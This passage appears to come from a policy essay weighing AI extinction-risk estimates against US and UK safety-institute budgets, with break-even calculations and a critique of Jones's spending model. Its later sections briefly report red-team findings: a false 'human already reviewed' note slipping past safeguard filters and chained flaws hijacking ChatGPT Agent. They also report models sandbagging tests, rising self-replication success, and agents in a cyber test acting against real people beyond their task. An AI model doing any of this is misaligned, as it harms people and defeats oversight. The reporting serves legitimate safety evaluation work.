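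It is not pessimistic to assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is seriously flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument by asking separately whether its theory is adequate, whether its model fits the case, and whether its calculations are correct. A hidden flaw in one argument is less dangerous if a second argument supports the same conclusion without sharing the first one's assumptions.

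Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for this, but one mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low, although the true risk may well have been negligible.

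Allowing for flawed reasoning makes very low estimates of AI extinction risk hard to defend. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million. If an official thinks the reasoning behind that figure has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and would put the risk at 1% in that case, the official should use about 1 in 10,000. The same correction barely changes a high estimate. If the researchers' 5% estimate has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 0.1%, the estimate falls only to 4.5%.

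The weak point is the probability of disaster if the argument fails, which is also a guess. A sceptic can say that extinction from AI would still be extremely unlikely in that case, but needs a separate reason to think so.

### Acting without a single probability

Some decision theorists reject the search for a single probability. In an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, people bet on the color of a ball drawn from either an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many prefer the first urn whether they bet on red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn is consistent with both choices. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

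The odds of an AI catastrophe are highly ambiguous, but aversion to ambiguity does not necessarily justify a small safety budget. A common rule for ambiguity-averse decisions is to judge each option by the worst probability in the plausible range. Under this rule, an official who thinks the risk of extinction lies somewhere between 0.01% and 5% must act as though it were 5%.

The rule has the opposite effect when the doubt is about whether the spending works. If a programme might remove some of the risk or none of it, the worst case is that it removes none, so the official should not spend the money. Ambiguity aversion therefore supports a small budget only through uncertainty about effectiveness, and it would count against any untested programme, including one for a danger everyone accepts.

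In spring 2011, American intelligence officials gave estimates from 30% or 40% up to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker can always condense such a range into a single figure. Statements of confidence are most useful when they indicate how much that figure might change as new information arrives.

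On this view, an official who has already chosen 5% as a best estimate shouldn't discount it again because confidence in it is low. Low confidence instead affects when to make decisions and how much research is worth. If a year of testing could move the estimate to 0.1% or to 20%, there is a good case for paying for the tests and for delaying expensive commitments that depend on the answer. There is no such case if no feasible research would move the estimate.

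### Ignoring very small probabilities

The sceptic may reply that, after enough discounting, the remaining probability is too small to act on. Philosophers discuss this problem using a story called Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom turned into a short dialogue in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a huge reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, so the mugger raises the promised reward until even a minute chance of receiving it outweighs the loss of the wallet, and anyone who always maximises expected value would have to hand the wallet over.

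Karnofsky argued that larger claims deserve less belief. If value is measured in units where ordinary actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a claim of value X also has a standard deviation of X, the shrinkage formula gives an adjusted value of X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Toby Ord replied in the comments that the problem was using unadjusted figures to calculate expected value, not expected value itself. He also argued that a normal or lognormal distribution is the wrong prior for such cases. Karnofsky's result relies on a normal distribution, in which extreme values are almost impossible. Under a prior that makes extreme values more likely, large claims can be discounted much less.

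In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The Comte de Buffon suggested a threshold of about 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century. This was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk that such men ignore. Monton's threshold is far lower, at around 1 in 2 quadrillion.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) explains why any such cut-off is awkward. Most people would swap a certainty of saving one life for a 99% chance of saving vastly more. If they keep making similar swaps, each cutting the probability by 1% of its current value and greatly increasing the number of lives, the chance of saving anyone falls below one in a million after about 1,375 swaps. Anyone who refuses that final gamble must either refuse a particular swap, however many more lives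 it offers, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people divide up the risk. A danger of 1 in 1,000 over a century is about 1 in 100,000 a year, or less than 1 in 30 million a day. An official who ignores risks below one in a million could ignore this one every day and still take a considerable risk over a lifetime.

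None of this matters much for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the possible losses are limited. If the US government counts only its 340 million living residents at $10 million each, the most it can lose is $3.4 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of that loss is worth $3.40, so a threat that improbable would justify almost no spending. The problem becomes serious only when the calculation includes enormous numbers of future people.

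*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a simpler reason to set Pascal's mugging aside: the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It compares the warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to cite either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

### Where the discounted estimates fall

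Safety regulators treat some risks as small enough to leave alone. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable, and 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industrial activity should normally impose on a member of the public. It expects companies to reduce risks between these two levels unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. The US Environmental Protection Agency applies the same two numbers to lifetime rather than yearly cancer risk at contaminated sites, which is much stricter.

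Extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. The table spreads each estimate evenly over the 74 years to 2100.

| Estimate | By 2100 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers' median, no discount | 5% | 1 in 1,500 |
| Sceptics and worried experts, geometric average | 1.7% | 1 in 4,400 |
| Superforecasters' 2022 median, no discount | 0.38% | 1 in 19,000 |
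| Lognormal with a median of 0.01%, mean | 0.14% | 1 in 52,000 |
| Shrinkage with equal weights (one order of magnitude each), mean | 0.08% | 1 in 88,000 |
| Mixing, with a 1% chance that the 5% is sound | 0.05% | 1 in 150,000 |
| Shrinkage with 20% weight on the estimate, mean | 0.007% | 1 in 1 million |
| titotal's main assumptions, mean | 0.002% | 1 in 3 million |

Most of the discounted figures fall between the two British limits, where a regulator would allow the activity but weigh the cost of reducing the risk against the benefit. Only titotal's assumptions put the figure clearly below one in a million a year, although a prior well below one in a million would also do so. All the discounted figures are far above Monton's threshold.

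The comparison is rough, since the risk probably varies from year to year and regulators designed these limits for hazards such as chemical plants. Regulators are usually stricter about accidents that could kill many people at once. Governments also spend money on some catastrophes whose probability is far below the limits. Ord and colleagues put the yearly probability of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion, and note that governments spend large sums on assessing the danger.

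Small reductions in risk can be worth funding because they add up. Highway agencies build crash barriers, though a barrier may lower a driver's risk of dying on any particular trip by less than 1 in 20 million. A programme that removes one ten-thousandth of a 0.05% risk lowers it by 1 in 20 million. A sceptic could dismiss that programme by applying the threshold to the *fall* in probability instead of to the risk itself, but the same test could also rule out crash barriers.

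## What discounted probabilities imply for spending

At $10 million a life, lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 20 million is worth $170 million to the United States. Budget-makers usually start from the other end, with a sum of money, and need to know how much risk it would have to remove. The break-even risk reduction is the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe at which the sum is worth spending:

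break-even risk reduction = cost ÷ (population × VSL × share of the population killed)

For American extinction, the share killed is 1 and the divisor is $3.4 quadrillion, so a $1 billion programme must lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million. CAISI's $15 million for 2026 must lower it by about 1 in 227 million.

These are absolute reductions. Dividing them by the probability of extinction gives the relative reduction, the share of the existing risk that the spending has to remove. The table gives this share for three budgets at several probabilities, including some of the discounted estimates and the superforecasters' figures from the 2022 tournament, which Hadshar summarised for the Forecasting Research Institute.

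| Probability of extinction from AI | $100 million | $1 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (AI researchers' median, no discount) | 0.00006% | 0.0006% | 0.06% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, by 2100) | 0.0008% | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 0.05% (a 1% chance that the 5% is sound) | 0.006% | 0.06% | 6% |
| 0.03% (superforecasters, by 2050) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.002% (titotal's main assumptions, mean) | 0.1% | 1.3% | impossible |
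| 0.0001% (superforecasters, by 2030) | 3% | 29% | impossible |

If the extinction probability is discounted a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, spending must remove a hundred times as large a share of the risk to pay for itself. Even then, $1 billion would only have to remove 0.06% of the risk. At a probability of one in a million, it would have to remove 29%, which is a lot to expect from any research programme. For $100 billion, much smaller discounts matter, and at the two lowest probabilities the money could not pay for itself even if it removed the whole risk.

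If a catastrophe would kill fewer people, the same spending must reduce its probability by more to be justified. If exactly 10% of Americans died, $1 billion would have to lower the probability by 1 in 340,000. That is 0.015% of the risk if AI progress is slow and 0.003% if it is rapid, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 median expert forecasts for 2100.

### Deadlines and time discounting

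The superforecasters judged extinction by 2100 to be 3,800 times as likely as extinction by 2030, so the choice of deadline can matter more than most reliability discounts. The right deadline depends on how long the programme's effects last. Testing a model that will be replaced next year may affect only the near-term risk, while a lasting method for controlling AI systems could lower the risk for the rest of the century.

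Time discounting lowers the value of preventing extinction at later dates. American agencies reduce future benefits by a fixed percentage a year, usually between 2% and 7%. At 7%, preventing a death in 2100 is worth about 1/150 of preventing one today. The next table shows the share of the risk that $1 billion must remove at different discount rates. It assumes that any extinction happens at the end of 2030, 2050 or 2100, and each later row includes the earlier periods.

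| Forecast from the 2022 tournament | Probability | No time discounting | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 29% | 33% | 39% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.008% | 0.05% | 0.35% |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.19% |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.003% | 0.005% | 0.013% |
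| AI experts, by 2100 | 3% | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.012% |

At a 7% discount rate, extending the deadline from 2050 to 2100 adds little to the case for spending. Only 8% of the superforecasters' estimated risk falls before 2050, but that share accounts for 72% of the discounted benefit.

### Whether the value of a statistical life fits extinction

The analysis so far values extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), commenting on the work of the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *Existential AI risk*, questions whether the public sees extinction that way. A government that pays to prevent a global disaster also protects foreigners, who contribute nothing to the cost, whereas most of the benefit of a safer American road goes to Americans.

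Chevalier uses asteroids to show what governments actually pay to reduce a catastrophic risk. The probability of an asteroid strike that would destroy all or much of the United States is about 2.4 in a million per year. By a generous estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion on detecting asteroids and learning to deflect them. If that halved the risk for ten years, the government paid about $0.75 million for each expected American life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation.

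With $0.75 million in the formula, $1 billion has to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 255,000. That is 0.1% of the risk the superforecasters estimate by 2100, so it may still be achievable. But it is far more than the entire risk they estimate by 2030. Low spending on asteroids is evidence of what governments are willing to pay, but it may be a mistake, so it is only weak evidence of what they should pay.

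The United States spent roughly $300 million on planetary defence in 2025, about 20 times CAISI's budget for 2026. If the superforecasters' probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is spread evenly over the years, the yearly risk is about 20 times that from asteroids, so the government spends some 400 times as much on asteroids per unit of risk. With their forecast for 2030 instead, the AI risk is about a twentieth of the asteroid risk, and CAISI's budget is almost exactly in proportion. Engineers do have a much clearer idea of how to deflect an asteroid than anyone has of how to control a highly capable AI.

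The reduction in risk needed to justify a budget also depends on the country's population. According to Chevalier, estimates of the VSL in Europe are about half the American figure. At $5 million for each of about 69 million people, the roughly $80 million a year that Britain had been spending on its AI Security Institute would be justified if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 1 in 4.3 million. That is some 50 times the reduction needed to justify CAISI's budget. Each government's calculation leaves out the benefit to people in other countries, which is most of the total, so a group of countries sharing the cost could justify programmes that none of them could justify alone.

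### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it gives no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (5% for full-scale nuclear war, 3% for engineered pandemics and 10% for AI), they put the total risk at a minimum of 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade. On these estimates, the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

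They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and expect it to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. At least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would die, so each American's risk falls by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
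3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so their share of the benefit is $517 billion. The result is more sensitive to the value placed on life than this margin suggests. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, which is closer to the thresholds analysts use for medical treatments, the benefit is $412 billion, and at $50,000 the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test.

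The 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to picture a very large set of worlds that differ from ours only in the things we are uncertain about. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of these worlds. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but 0.1 points is about 5% of the total risk they estimate for the decade. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, or 27% of that risk.

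In the cautious estimate, if all of the risks were half as large and the package still removed the same share of them, the benefit would fall to $323 billion, less than the cost. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of a statistical life of $11.8 million and time discounting at 3%, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, about 20 times the cost. That benefit would still exceed the cost if the probabilities were divided by ten to account for their unreliability, but not if they were divided by a hundred.

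Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance in a package whose itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for pandemics. They also argue that the pandemic measures pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks on the scale of COVID-19, which doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented. The package could therefore pass or fail the test regardless of how well the AI money was spent.

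Considered alone, the AI money needs a smaller reduction in risk to break even. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of a 10% AI risk per century is about 1% per decade, so the money would have to remove 0.15% of that risk. Discounting the estimate tenfold raises the required share to 1.5%, and discounting it a hundredfold raises it to 15%. Spread over the decade, $10 billion is $1 billion a year, about 67 times CAISI's funding for 2026.

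### Jones's optimal budget

A programme that passes the break-even test may still be too large or too small. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looks for the budget at which the last dollar brings exactly a dollar of benefit. The model has a single danger, extinction from AI at the end of a ten-year period, and people can spend part of their income during those years to make it less likely. The risk falls along a curve:

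remaining risk = initial risk × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

Here φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, G is total spending measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case, the initial risk is 1%, and φ and ξ are both one-half. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%.

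Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. The danger comes after ten years, when a 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40, so the value falls to $7.5 million. Discounted at 1% a year, this is worth about 120 years of consumption.

The optimal budget in the main case is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. At an initial risk of 0.5%, the optimum is 8.3%. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

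If the risk is low enough or money does too little, the optimum is zero. That happens when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where T is the length of the period in years and WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of income. In the main case WTP is 0.6 (half of 1%, times 120), so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. At a risk of 0.1% it is 0.3, and the best budget is nothing at all. The optimum is also zero at a 1% risk if φ or ξ is five times smaller.

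Different discounting methods reduce the researchers' 5% to 0.08%, 0.05%, 0.007% and 0.002%. All four estimates are below 0.1%, and they cover the whole period to 2100, while Jones's risk falls within ten years. On his main assumptions about effectiveness, none of them would justify any spending, which counts against the claim that even heavily discounted probabilities justify much larger budgets.

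Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks spread evenly from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, but zero in 33.1%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones still recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also concludes that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial spending on safety. It calculates how much risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept a 45% risk if extra consumption loses its value slowly as people get richer (a risk-aversion coefficient of 1), but only 0.28% with a coefficient of 1.5 and about 1 in 87,000 with a coefficient of 2. These figures show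 that a small risk of extinction can outweigh enormous wealth, but not how much risk a safety budget would remove.

### Checking Jones's accounts

Jones's main result, a budget of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, fails a simple check. The total is 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person at his figure of about $85,000 of GDP per person. Yet he calculates that people would pay only $100,000 each to remove the entire 1% risk, and this budget removes a third of it.

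Jones measures spending and the value of life in different units. He expresses spending as a share of ten years' income, and his risk curve includes the risk reduction from all ten years of spending. But he expresses the value of life in years of consumption, and his equation for the optimum treats one year of consumption as equal to ten years of income. In effect, the model includes the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of its cost.

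In consistent units, the budget removes 0.33 percentage points of risk. At 120 years of consumption per life, that is worth about 0.4 years of income, a quarter of the cost. The optimal budget is zero, because even the first dollar returns only 42 cents. The exact version of Jones's zero-spending test gives 4.2 instead of 3 in the main case, and charging for all ten years divides that by ten. The model also treats GDP and consumption as equal, though American GDP per person is about 50% larger than consumption per person. Correcting for this lowers the return to about 28 cents.

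Charging the full cost has the same effect as dividing the initial risk by ten. The table treats GDP and consumption as equal, as Jones does, and changes only the number of years charged.

| Assumption changed from the main case | Jones's optimum, share of GDP a year | Return on the first dollar, all ten years charged | Optimum, all ten years charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1% risk) | 15.8% | $0.42 | 0 |
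| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 | 0 |
| 80% of the risk removable | 20.8% | $0.68 | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | $1.55 | 4.9% |
| Initial risk of 5% | not reported | $2.12 | 8.3% |

Spending becomes worthwhile once the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4%. With the same ranges of assumptions, the change also raises the share of simulated cases in which no spending is worthwhile from 33.1% to roughly 85%. In Jones's simulations with risks of up to 10%, that share rises from 12.8% to about half.

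Jones's first circulated draft, from January 2025, used the same units, and its main result was already 15.8%. In slides from August 2025, Jones repeated the calibration and the simulation results and concluded that $100 billion a year is easy to justify. In the abstract of the chapter published later, Jones still finds at least 1% of GDP justified in most scenarios. The back-of-the-envelope figure in the same abstract, 5% of GDP a year against a 1% risk over two decades, does spread the cost correctly, but it is the amount worth paying to remove the whole risk and doesn't account for how little the money might achieve.

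In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, objects to the model's assumptions. He doubts the survey probabilities and asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the death of every individual. He also points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development, so their cost is hard to separate from the cost of having less AI. For comparison, he puts American spending on climate change at 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

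### Why budgets in the billions are a separate question

When optimal spending is zero in the corrected model, that result depends on a part of the curve for which Jones has no evidence, so it is a weaker argument for leaving CAISI's budget alone than it appears. He chose the curve by guessing how much risk a full year of GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove. The estimated effect of a small budget is therefore little more than a proportional share of that guess. In the model, the first $1 billion removes about 1/45,000 of the removable risk, and the hundredth billion removes almost exactly as much.

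In practice, a government with $1 billion can usually fund the most promising projects first, whereas one spending $31 trillion would have to fund almost any project described as safety work. A curve that is about right for trillions could therefore greatly underestimate the effect of the first billion.

If the risk of extinction is 1% and spending can remove half of it, the first $1 billion on Jones's curve lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 9 million. To break even, it would have to lower it by 1 in 3.4 million, or 1/17,000 of the removable risk. So if early money is only three times as effective as the curve implies, $1 billion is worth spending, even though 15.8% of GDP is not.

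Jones's own paper suggests a much more optimistic assumption before introducing the curve, that spending 1% more would plausibly cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its value. He multiplies this effectiveness (0.01) by a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption to get a budget of at least 1.8% of GDP. The same units correction lowers this to 0.18% of GDP, still about $56 billion a year. At a ten-year risk of 0.05%, it would be about $2.8 billion a year.

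If that rule also held for small budgets, doubling a budget from $1 billion to $2 billion would lower a 1% risk by about 1 in 14,500, which is worth $235 billion. On the curve, the same extra billion is worth $380 million. The first value is about 600 times the second, a difference as large as many of the reliability discounts that sceptics and worried experts argue about.

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the danger. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* said Jones's argument has the same gap, and feared that spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good.

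The more effective a $1 billion programme is, therefore, the more the probability can be discounted before the programme stops being worth its cost. If it removes one part in 1,000 of the risk, it breaks even at a probability of 0.03%, so the researchers' 5% could be about 170 times too high and the money would still be well spent. At one part in 10,000, the break-even probability is 0.3%, so the 5% could be 17 times too high. At one part in 100,000, it is 2.9%, and halving the 5% is enough to make the programme a bad buy.

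## What extra public money would buy

An official could accept the AI researchers' 5% estimate and still refuse to spend more because they doubt the money would lower the risk. Examining that doubt means looking at what specific sums would pay for and what public money has achieved so far.

### Two proposals for the American centre

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI would need about $84 million a year to do all the work the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to it. A minimal version would cost $26 million, close to what the administration has requested for 2027.

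| Purpose in the full version | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Running the tests and tracking AI progress | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards, working with industry | 10.2 |
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts and grants, computing | about 32 |

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year. Its percentages work out to roughly 185 employees and about $6 million for computing in the full version. The minimal version could run basic tests for the worst dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. Even in the full version, working with researchers who study how to control AI systems is only part of the smallest budget item.

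IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it matched Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That figure looks too high. British public spending is about £1.35 trillion and American federal spending is about $7 trillion, so the American equivalent of Britain's £60 million would be roughly $300 million, or $500 million if state and local spending is included.

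The Federation of American Scientists, another think tank, has published a more ambitious plan, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It puts running costs at $67–155 million a year and set-up costs at $155–275 million. Between 40% and 60% of the staff would do technical research, including alignment research. Much of the set-up money would presumably go on a computing facility secure enough to keep out a hostile state. The facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its 2024 models. But it would need strong security because some tests require a copy of the model itself, and a centre that stored copies carelessly could leak a dangerous model to the people it was meant to stop. A half-finished facility would be almost useless, so the benefits of spending may arrive in steps.

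The next table applies the American break-even formula to these sums. The last two columns show the share of the risk that the money must remove to break even if the probability of extinction is 0.05% or 0.002%, two of the discounted versions of the researchers' 5% estimate.

| Proposal | Cost | Break-even risk reduction | Share of a 0.05% risk | Share of a 0.002% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, minimal, one year | $26 million | 1 in 130 million | 0.0015% | 0.04% |
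| IFP, full, one year | $84 million | 1 in 40 million | 0.005% | 0.12% |
| FAS, one year's running costs | $67–155 million | 1 in 51 million to 1 in 22 million | 0.004–0.009% | 0.1–0.2% |
| FAS, set-up and five years | $490 million to $1.05 billion | 1 in 6.9 million to 1 in 3.2 million | 0.03–0.06% | 0.7–1.5% |

At an extinction risk of 0.05%, a year of IFP's full budget pays for itself if it cuts that risk by one part in 20,000. At 0.002%, it would have to cut the risk by about one part in 800. No experiment could detect effects this small, so the spending has to be judged indirectly, by whether publicly funded testers find dangerous flaws and whether anyone fixes them.

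### What public money has bought so far

In July 2025, CAISI's testers examined ChatGPT Agent, an AI system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. They found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but seems to have found the flaws after its release.

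Britain's AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed product settings, fixed how it enforced its own rules and retrained some of the programs that flag dangerous requests. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated methods to get past every safeguard, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

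Anthropic let both institutes test its safeguards before releasing models. They found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the early filters. Another of their attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

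These accounts come from companies that volunteered for the tests and benefit from looking cooperative. NIST also credits CAISI with concrete security improvements, but it cites the same two blog posts. Some of the flaws might have been found anyway, since OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours. Still, the companies describe specific flaws and repairs, so the testing probably achieved something.

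Comparing AISI with CAISI gives a rough idea of what more money buys. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI has also tested more than 30 advanced models and built free testing software that companies and other governments use, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its then director, Beaumont (2025). But this compares only two institutes, which differ in more than money.

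### How much of this bears on catastrophe

Much of this work is ordinary security. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) reports that two British pilot projects using AI to strengthen cyber defences helped find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. That may well be worth the money, but it has almost nothing to do with extinction. The same is true of fixing the ChatGPT Agent flaws, which mainly threatened individual users. The Cabinet Office's plans for responding to serious incidents with autonomous AI agents are more relevant, but at an early stage.

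Safeguards against biological misuse are more relevant to extinction risk, because an engineered pandemic could kill a large share of humanity. The AI Security Institute found that, for some kinds of dangerous request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier. Government testing may have contributed to such improvements, along with the companies' own work. However, the institute reported in 2025 that models anyone can download were only four to eight months behind the best private ones. Users can often remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so better safeguards on the leading models may delay misuse by months without preventing it.

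AISI's work on loss of control has mostly produced measurements, which make people safer only if someone acts on them. In its simplified tests of self-replication (an AI copying itself to other computers), models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could also deliberately underperform in tests when told to, but the institute had seen no evidence of them attempting either behaviour unprompted.

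The public spending most directly aimed at preventing extinction is probably the research funded by Britain's Alignment Project. One of its first 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit building an AI system designed to have as little drive to act as possible. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes what the grantees hope to do, but it is too early to know whether any of the projects will work.

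### Reasons to expect little from extra money

Few people are qualified for this work, and AI companies can pay them far more than governments do. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 in its estimate and warns that senior researchers would cost more. If CAISI hires someone from a company's safety team, the company loses some of the safety work that CAISI gains. More money also can't protect staff from politics. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

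However, the extra money would also buy higher pay, and grants can reach people who would never join a government. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and its grantees include economists at Yale and MIT. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. Funding the other 41 at £500,000 each would have cost about £20 million, though reviewers presumably thought them weaker. A shortage of staff is therefore a better argument against multiplying CAISI's payroll by 50 than against a larger grants programme.

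The companies' control over access is a more serious obstacle. AISI acknowledges in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its tests benefited from non-public tools and details that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to share. Companies can also limit what the public learns. The MP Liam Byrne told Burnham in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to a transcript he published. In the United States, no law obliges the companies or the rest of the government to listen to CAISI.

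A larger budget can make companies more willing to cooperate, because skilled testers are more useful to them and a secure facility makes it less risky to hand over a model. AISI has no regulatory powers, yet companies keep working with it. A company with something to hide could still refuse, and then only a law requiring access would help. Passing one would cost very little, so the fact that companies can refuse supports giving testers more authority at least as much as it supports a small budget.

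Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have an Alignment Project grant to make AI training more predictable, and they will test whether a technical change can speed it up. Safety testing can also help developers build more capable products. To learn how dangerous a model could be, testers must find the set-up in which it performs best, and developers could use the same set-up in their products.

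Funders can turn down the worst projects of this kind, and testers can keep some results private. The sums are also tiny compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable. Far fewer people work on safety, so the same sum makes a larger difference there, and money too small to speed AI up could still make it safer. The objection therefore bears more on which projects to fund than on the size of the budget.

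Testing can also do harm directly. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it has since tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and resumed most of the paused tests. The break-even reductions are so small that even a slight chance of a testing accident causing a catastrophe could cancel the benefit, so part of any new money should go on containment.

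Finally, public money may replace private money. If a government tests models for free, companies may test less themselves, and donors may move to other causes. The Alignment Project's history suggests the opposite. It began with just over £15 million and grew to £27 million as new partners joined. OpenAI, one of those partners, says its contribution increases the number of vetted projects the fund can support, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI would otherwise have spent the money on its own safety research.

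Even where public money does replace private money, companies and donors can spend what they save on something else. If $84 million from the government led them to cut their safety spending by $42 million, total safety spending would rise by only $42 million, but the net cost to society would also be only $42 million. A treasury that counted only its own costs would count the full $84 million, so it would need the extra safety work to be twice as effective to justify the spending.

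### Paying to find out

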